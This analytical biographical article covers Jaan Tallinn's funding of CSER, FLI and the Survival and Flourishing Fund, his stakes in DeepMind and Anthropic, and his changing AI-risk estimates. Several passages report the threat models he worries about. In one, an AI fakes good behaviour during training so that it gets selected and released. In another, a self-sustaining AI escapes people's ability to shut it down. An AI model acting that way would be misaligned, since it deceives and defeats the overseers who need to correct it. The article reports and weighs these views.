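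Tallinn, Price and Rees founded CSER in 2012. Tallinn contributed close to $200,000 and brought the concern about AI, and Rees had the scientific standing. Price had the idea of bringing them together, and later described his role as "academic engineering", by which he meant building the communities of experts that such problems need.

CSER concentrated on dangers from human technology, because its founders thought that natural ones, such as asteroids, were better studied and probably smaller. By 2018 it had about 20 researchers, who studied climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons as well as AI. Tallinn told Popular Science that the other subjects were "really just gateway drugs". He hoped that people who came to CSER because of a widely accepted threat, such as climate change, would stay because of AI.

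His colleagues had other priorities. When Sergay asked Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, whether these risks kept him awake, he first named nuclear war, climate change and the loss of species. He said that AI wasn't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A Cambridge zoologist told Price that AI risk seemed far-fetched compared with engineered bacteria. Price had started with AI and then moved on to the other risks. CSER later produced a separate centre for AI, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Price said was concerned with making the most of AI's benefits as well as with its dangers.

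Tallinn's money helped start CSER, but the centre needed other donors to grow. Ó hÉigeartaigh called Templeton's support "absolutely central" to CSER's recent success. He was speaking to an interviewer from Templeton, so he had a reason to praise the funder, but the grant did pay for five postdoctoral researchers.

### FLI and a co-founder who needed little persuading

Tallinn founded FLI in the Boston area in March 2014 with Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads it, and with Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Tegmark and Aguirre had also founded FQXi, whose Copenhagen conference Tallinn had addressed, so his contacts among physicists helped him with both CSER and FLI.

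Tallinn claims less credit for persuading Tegmark than for persuading Price, and told Labenz that Tegmark was already "very primed" to the arguments. FLI is therefore weaker evidence than CSER that a famous programmer's name could change minds. Tallinn's contribution to FLI was probably closer to what he described to Edge as "cross-pollination", introducing people from different organisations and helping them coordinate their work. FLI also found a much richer donor early on in Elon Musk, who gave it $10 million in 2015. It later became known for its open letters on AI.

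Tallinn told Edge that physicists were over-represented in the groups he supported, which he attributed to physics teaching people to see the world neutrally. He had also studied physics and presented his case at a physics conference, so he was likely to meet physicists. A cosmologist, a philosopher and an MIT physicist could make the subject respectable, but none of them was an expert on AI. Karnofsky had worried in 2011 that the people best able to answer SIAI's arguments were ignoring them, but in 2015 Tallinn told Edge that AI researchers and people working on AI safety were about to publish a research agenda they agreed on.

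### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

Since 2019 much of Tallinn's giving has gone through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Andrew Critch, a mathematician and former MIRI researcher, set up the fund with Tallinn's support. It started with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Tallinn funded. SFF evaluates applications and recommends grants, which donors then make.

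The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) explains the method. Twelve evaluators, called recommenders, estimated how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, and revised their estimates as they talked. Tallinn entered similar estimates for the recommenders to show how much he wanted to defer to each. Software used these estimates to simulate many ways of delegating the money, and Tallinn could adjust the final amounts.

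With this method, a group can receive a large grant even if only some recommenders favour it. In 2025 MIRI was awarded $1,607,000, the third-largest recommendation in the round. Of that, $1,561,000 came from the three recommenders on the "Freedom Track" and only $46,000 from the six on the "Main Track". Two of those six, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, were MIRI's chief executive and president, and presumably had to recuse themselves from discussing it.

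The yearly totals in the table come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and its later announcements, and Tallinn's grants to MIRI come from the fund's list of recommendations. The yearly totals include other donors' money, and the 2026 figure covers only the main round.

| Year | Total for SFF's grant rounds | Tallinn's grants to MIRI for general support |
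|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $5.4 million | $823,000 |
| 2021 | $19.4 million | None |
| 2022 | $18.1 million | None |
| 2023 | $42.3 million | None |
| 2024 | $24.0 million | $54,000 |
| 2025 | $34.9 million | $1,607,000 |
| 2026 | $63.6 million | None |

Tallinn was the only donor in the 2025 round. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined him in 2026. The individual grants for 2026 add up to about $34.1 million from Tallinn and $29.0 million from Moskovitz. Tallinn therefore gave about as much as in 2025, and Moskovitz accounts for nearly all of the increase in the total. About $9 million of Tallinn's 2026 money is in matching pledges, which he pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors.

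Most of the money goes to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) lists about $29 million in recommendations for AI that year and about $2.5 million for biosecurity.

Tallinn also gives outside these rounds. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) reports that his donations funded $51 million in grants in 2024, more than twice the total for SFF's rounds that year. He had pledged at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of the cryptocurrency ether. That price was $2,100, so the minimum was $42 million. One of the largest grants was $4 million to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, from an SFF committee that chooses recipients without waiting for applications.

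Early on, Tallinn seems to have started with small gifts and increased them for groups that lasted. His gifts to SIAI went from $5,000 to more than $600,000 in nine years, and his support for CSER also began with a fairly small sum. His grants through SFF don't follow that pattern. MIRI had lasted longer than almost any other group he supported, yet it received no general support in four of the seven years in the table. His largest grant of 2026, $2,732,000, went to Oath Technologies, which had never appeared in SFF's list.

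SFF can start small by awarding a "speculation grant" before a round is finished, then offering a matching pledge to test whether other donors also want to support the group. In 2025 it awarded MIRI a $215,000 speculation grant and a $1,392,000 matching pledge, although SFF's list now marks the whole amount as matching. If MIRI raised enough to claim the full amount, Tallinn has given the institute more than $3 million since 2009. In the first half of 2020 MIRI received the largest of his SFF grants, but its 2025 award was less than 5% of the total SFF recommended to him.

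## How his views and strategy changed up to 2026

In 2011 Tallinn's main fear was a hard takeoff. By 2018 he had other fears too, and he told the effective altruism conference in San Francisco that he missed having "one fairly crisp idea of what might go wrong".

The new scenario he described there came from deep learning, in which developers train a large network on examples instead of writing rules for it. Such systems might match or surpass human ability without understanding their own workings. They couldn't easily redesign themselves then, so a hard takeoff in a laboratory wouldn't be an immediate danger. But people would no longer be the best planners on the planet, and Tallinn thought that could be enough to destabilise the world. He found this scenario messier than Yudkowsky's and funded a project in Berkeley to reconcile the competing ideas.

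His list of worries grew partly because he judges arguments by checking them for bugs, and more people were now making arguments that passed this check. Loosely defined scenarios are also harder to check than precise ones, so his method tends to add worries faster than it removes them.

### "Summon and tame"

Tallinn spoke to Labenz in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. He said AI research had moved steadily towards methods that people understood less. In the 1980s, programmers interviewed experts and wrote down their rules. Later, developers trained systems on examples that people had labelled. By 2023, they were giving systems vast amounts of unlabelled data and letting them find the patterns on their own. Tallinn called this "summon and tame": a company spends hundreds of millions of dollars producing a mind that nobody designed, examines it and then tries to control it.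 He expected this to work only while the minds were fairly weak.

He also worried about a problem he said he had known nothing about a decade earlier. Training selects a system for its behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour. In the case that scared him most, a system realises it is in training and behaves well so that its developers will select it and eventually let it out.

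Tallinn still saw recursive self-improvement as the most obvious threshold. He told Labenz that once language models could develop AI better than human researchers, the most capable systems on the planet would appear without human help. He added that those systems might not be language models. This makes his 2018 scenario less reassuring, because a model that can't understand itself might still build a different kind of AI that can.

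### AI that no longer needs people

By April 2026 Tallinn had begun to call the main danger "self-sustaining AI", which he told Hsu could build its own infrastructure and improve itself without people. He uses the idea to answer those who say that people can always pull the plug, and he said that people tried to do that with COVID and it is still going. People can shut AI down today because it depends on them for chips, power and repairs, but self-sustaining AI would not.

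He suggested imagining an AI company that gradually automates the jobs of its programmers, then its managers and finally its chief executive, while continuing to develop AI. If enough companies do the same, the economy starts to serve AI instead of people. Robots build data centres, which compete with farms for land and displace them. As people lose their jobs, the economic incentive to provide for them weakens, and eventually they may starve. In this scenario, ordinary competition pushes people out without anyone having to build a superintelligence overnight.

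Tallinn admitted that this version was probably unlikely because it had too many steps, the same objection he had made to Karnofsky's oracle in 2011, but he liked it because it was easy to understand. It also relies on economics, and he had told Labenz in 2023 that he had "a lot of confusion" about how the economy works. He didn't explain who would buy the automated companies' products once people had no wages. The buyers would have to be other automated companies or the few people who owned the companies.

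Tallinn accepts that a slow loss of control would at least give people time to respond, and has pointed to human cloning and nuclear weapons as technologies that people managed to restrain. But he still thinks it could happen faster, with an AI in a data centre improving itself without waiting for better chips. He also thinks a system barely able to survive on its own, or to do massive damage, might be tempted to act before anyone has built a superintelligence.

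### What his estimates measure

Tallinn's later estimates are hard to compare with the "double digits" he gave Karnofsky, because he attached different conditions to them.

| Date and source | Outcome | Condition | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023, Labenz | A disaster that ends life | Developers use ten times more computing power for training | One generation of models | 1% to 50% |
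| April 2023, Labenz | "we're just going to die" | Nobody can constrain and slow the largest experiments | None given | No figure, but "fairly confident" |
| April 2026, Hsu | Humanity is "doomed" | Tallinn stops working on AI risk | None given | About 80% |
| December 2026, BBC interview | Human extinction | Governments don't act to regulate AI | "a few years" | No figure |

In 2023 he reduced his range of 1% to 50% for the risk from each generation to a single number, about 7%, by taking the geometric mean. He thought developers could manage five or six more tenfold increases, after which humanity would be "more likely dead than not". But at 7% a step, the risk of disaster over six steps is only about 35% (1 − 0.93^6), and it would take ten steps to push it above half. His conclusion would hold if the risk were about 11% a step over six steps, or 13% over five, and both figures are well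 within his range.

Tallinn said each tenfold increase was taking 6 to 18 months, so five or six would take between two and a half and nine years. Labenz asked whether GPT-4 had carried the same risk. Tallinn was tempted to say no, since everyone had survived, but decided that it would have been unreasonable to put the risk below 1% beforehand. Surviving one generation of models is weak evidence about his estimate, because a 7% risk still leaves a 93% chance of survival.

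The 80% figure applies to a world in which Tallinn gives up and spends his time dancing. When Hsu's colleague asked for an overall estimate, he declined because he feared creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. His estimate for the real world is presumably lower than 80% by however much he thinks his own work helps. It is still above 50% unless he thinks his work has a very large effect.

International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026) quotes the December warning from a clip of his BBC interview with Laura Kuenssberg. The warning sounds more extreme than the 80%, but is close to what he told Labenz in 2023 about a world that fails to constrain AI. The numbers therefore can't show that he has become steadily more pessimistic.

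His expectations about timing have changed more clearly. In 2011 he gave AGI at least a 10% chance of arriving within two decades. In April 2026 he said the time left was probably "years, not decades", though he was highly uncertain. He mostly deferred to *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast he had supported.

### A voice inside the companies

Tallinn introduced himself to Hassabis at a conference, invested in DeepMind and eventually joined its board, which made it easier to invest in other companies. By 2023 he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). Only a few did fundamental AI research. He told Labenz that he had backed those few for influence rather than profit, and considered these investments close to his philanthropy.

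He didn't want his money to speed them up, so he avoided majority stakes and tried to invest "just enough to have a voice". He told founders that he was investing his own money and could walk away from profits, so he would support them if they felt uneasy about, for example, a defence contract. He told Semafor that he aimed to "displace money that doesn't care".

A small stake limits an investor's influence, but the company can still spend all of the money on computing power. Tallinn had also given a good reason in 2018 to doubt that such companies would put safety first. He said that an organisation pursuing both profit and the good of the world has to sacrifice some of one for the other. At the time, he was supporting almost entirely nonprofits, and he thought that AGI companies' plans to turn fundamental research into a commercial advantage almost never worked.

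Three years later he led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. He had known Amodei since at least the call with Karnofsky, and had met him regularly when Amodei worked at OpenAI. Tallinn offered to fund OpenAI's safety research but never put money into the company. When he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, Tallinn contacted him immediately. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Anthropic's founders thought OpenAI wasn't focused enough on safety. Tallinn was glad that a safety-focused company would exist, but he thought "this is proliferation", since another competitor could speed up the race.

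He declined a seat on Anthropic's board. In 2026 he said that taking it would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work at FLI. He had wanted someone he trusted to represent his concerns, and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI.

Tallinn became a board observer, which restricted what he could say in public. Labenz asked him about a leaked document in which Anthropic reportedly planned to raise about $5 billion and warned that companies that fell behind in 2025 and 2026 might never catch up. Tallinn said he couldn't comment on its accuracy because of his position. He said only that, if accurate, it was strong evidence of a race "that is going to get us killed".

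That same month he told Semafor that "Plan A failed". The companies he had funded were worried in private but avoided doing anything about it in public, and none of them had signed FLI's letter asking for a pause. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic far more careful than its rivals, and said it had delayed its chatbot Claude to deal with safety concerns. But he wasn't sure anyone should be building such systems.

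Tallinn's own account of the AI race supports the charge that he helped to fund it. He told Hsu that Hassabis had hoped to build a comfortable lead and then use it to make AI safer. That plan failed because OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI entered the race and stayed close behind. Tallinn had led the first investment in Anthropic.

The best defence is that Anthropic's founders would probably have found the money elsewhere, perhaps from people who cared less about safety. If so, Tallinn did little to speed up the race and mainly gained some influence, though it seems to have been weak. In April 2026 Hsu asked whether he had helped to persuade Anthropic to delay the release of Mythos, its most capable model at the time. "Not directly," Tallinn answered. He said that each stakeholder had less say as the company grew, and that events moved too fast for him to follow from outside the Bay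 Area. He didn't think he could make a company do something it didn't want to do. In these interviews he names no decision at DeepMind or Anthropic that he changed.

No reliable figure exists for the value of his Anthropic stake. Hsu got an estimate of about $10 billion from an AI but warned that it could be totally wrong, and Tallinn neither confirmed nor corrected it. Fortune (2020) cited an estimate of $900 million for his total wealth in 2019. If the stake is worth even a fraction of the AI's figure, a halt to training could cost him a great deal of money, so his calls for one are hard to dismiss as self-interest.

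### From the pause letter to public demand

Tallinn told Hsu that he had started by supporting a few niche groups and trying to make AI risk respectable, especially in academia. CSER and FLI came out of that effort. He then approached legislators, directly or through FLI, and by 2026 he was trying to create public demand for rules.

FLI's 2023 letter came midway through this change. FLI had previously called for debate, as *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast* notes, but the letter called for a pause. Tallinn traced it to an FLI call on 21 March, a week after GPT-4 came out. Many people were worried, including some inside AI companies, and he wanted them to know that others were worried too. The companies had also talked about being careful at some later stage without saying when, and Tallinn suggested that they start now.

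FLI put the six-month limit into some drafts of the letter and took it out of others. It finally kept the limit because companies that rejected an indefinite pause could say they would have accepted a short one, so people would learn less from their refusal. Tens of thousands of people signed within days, whereas FLI's earlier letters had drawn about a thousand signatures at most, but the companies didn't pause.

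In 2026 Tallinn told Hsu that the limit had been partly meant to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without governments. The letter did ask governments to step in if the companies wouldn't stop. But in April 2023 he still thought it might lead to a pause, and gave both success and failure at least a 10% chance. His later account makes the failure sound more planned than it was.

After the letter, Tallinn told Semafor that the best thing governments could do was cap the computing power used to train new models. He compared training to enriching uranium, because both use so much energy that they are hard to hide. Copying a finished model is much harder to control. Semafor's reporter doubted that regulation could work if building killer robots might soon take only a laptop. Tallinn agreed that destroying the world gets easier every year, but he expected the big companies to do it first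 if nobody stopped them.

FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence replaced the deadline with a condition. As Tallinn describes it, scientists and society should broadly agree before anyone rushes to build an AI that people would probably lose control of. He told Hsu that his work with legislators "really hasn't gone far with this US administration", and he thought politicians would find it easier to act if voters demanded it. But people in the West would call AI bad if asked about it, and wouldn't mention it if asked what was bad in the world. He favoured public demonstrations of what AI could do. He even considered OpenClaw, a program that lets AI models act on a user's behalf, a net positive, because most of its risks would exist without it but fewer people would see them.

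Most people who worry about AI worry about their jobs, and some critics think governments should start with harms of that kind. People are already suffering them, so officials can measure them and check whether a rule helps, which nobody can do with a forecast of extinction. Companies can also go on causing ordinary harm while lawmakers debate the risk of extinction. Alondra Nelson, who helped write the US government's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told Semafor's readers that governments could do a lot about all of AI's risks. She wanted companies to be open about their training data and models, and to give the public a say before release instead of using people as experimental subjects.

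In his conversation with Hsu, Tallinn replies that the other problems are real and need attention, but that solving them won't save anyone from extinction. He thinks people who fear extinction should say so, and not campaign on a more popular issue in the hope of a useful side effect. In 2018 he had been happy for CSER to attract people with "gateway drugs" such as climate change. His newer position is more candid, but which problem a government with limited time should tackle first still depends on whether his estimate of the danger is roughly right.

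In the December 2026 BBC interview he called for a moratorium on training new models at the frontier of AI capability. People could keep using existing models while they prepared for the next steps, according to Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026). He gave a version of the argument he had found on *Overcoming Bias*, saying that developers increasingly use AI to create more capable AI, so its abilities grow exponentially. He said no government fully understood what could happen if it did nothing. The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026) reports that he saw some progress in the Trump administration's decision to block the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. In April he had praised Anthropic, which he had helped to fund, for voluntarily holding back a model.

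That week, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei had announced that Anthropic would unilaterally delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* forecast that Tallinn relies on, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.
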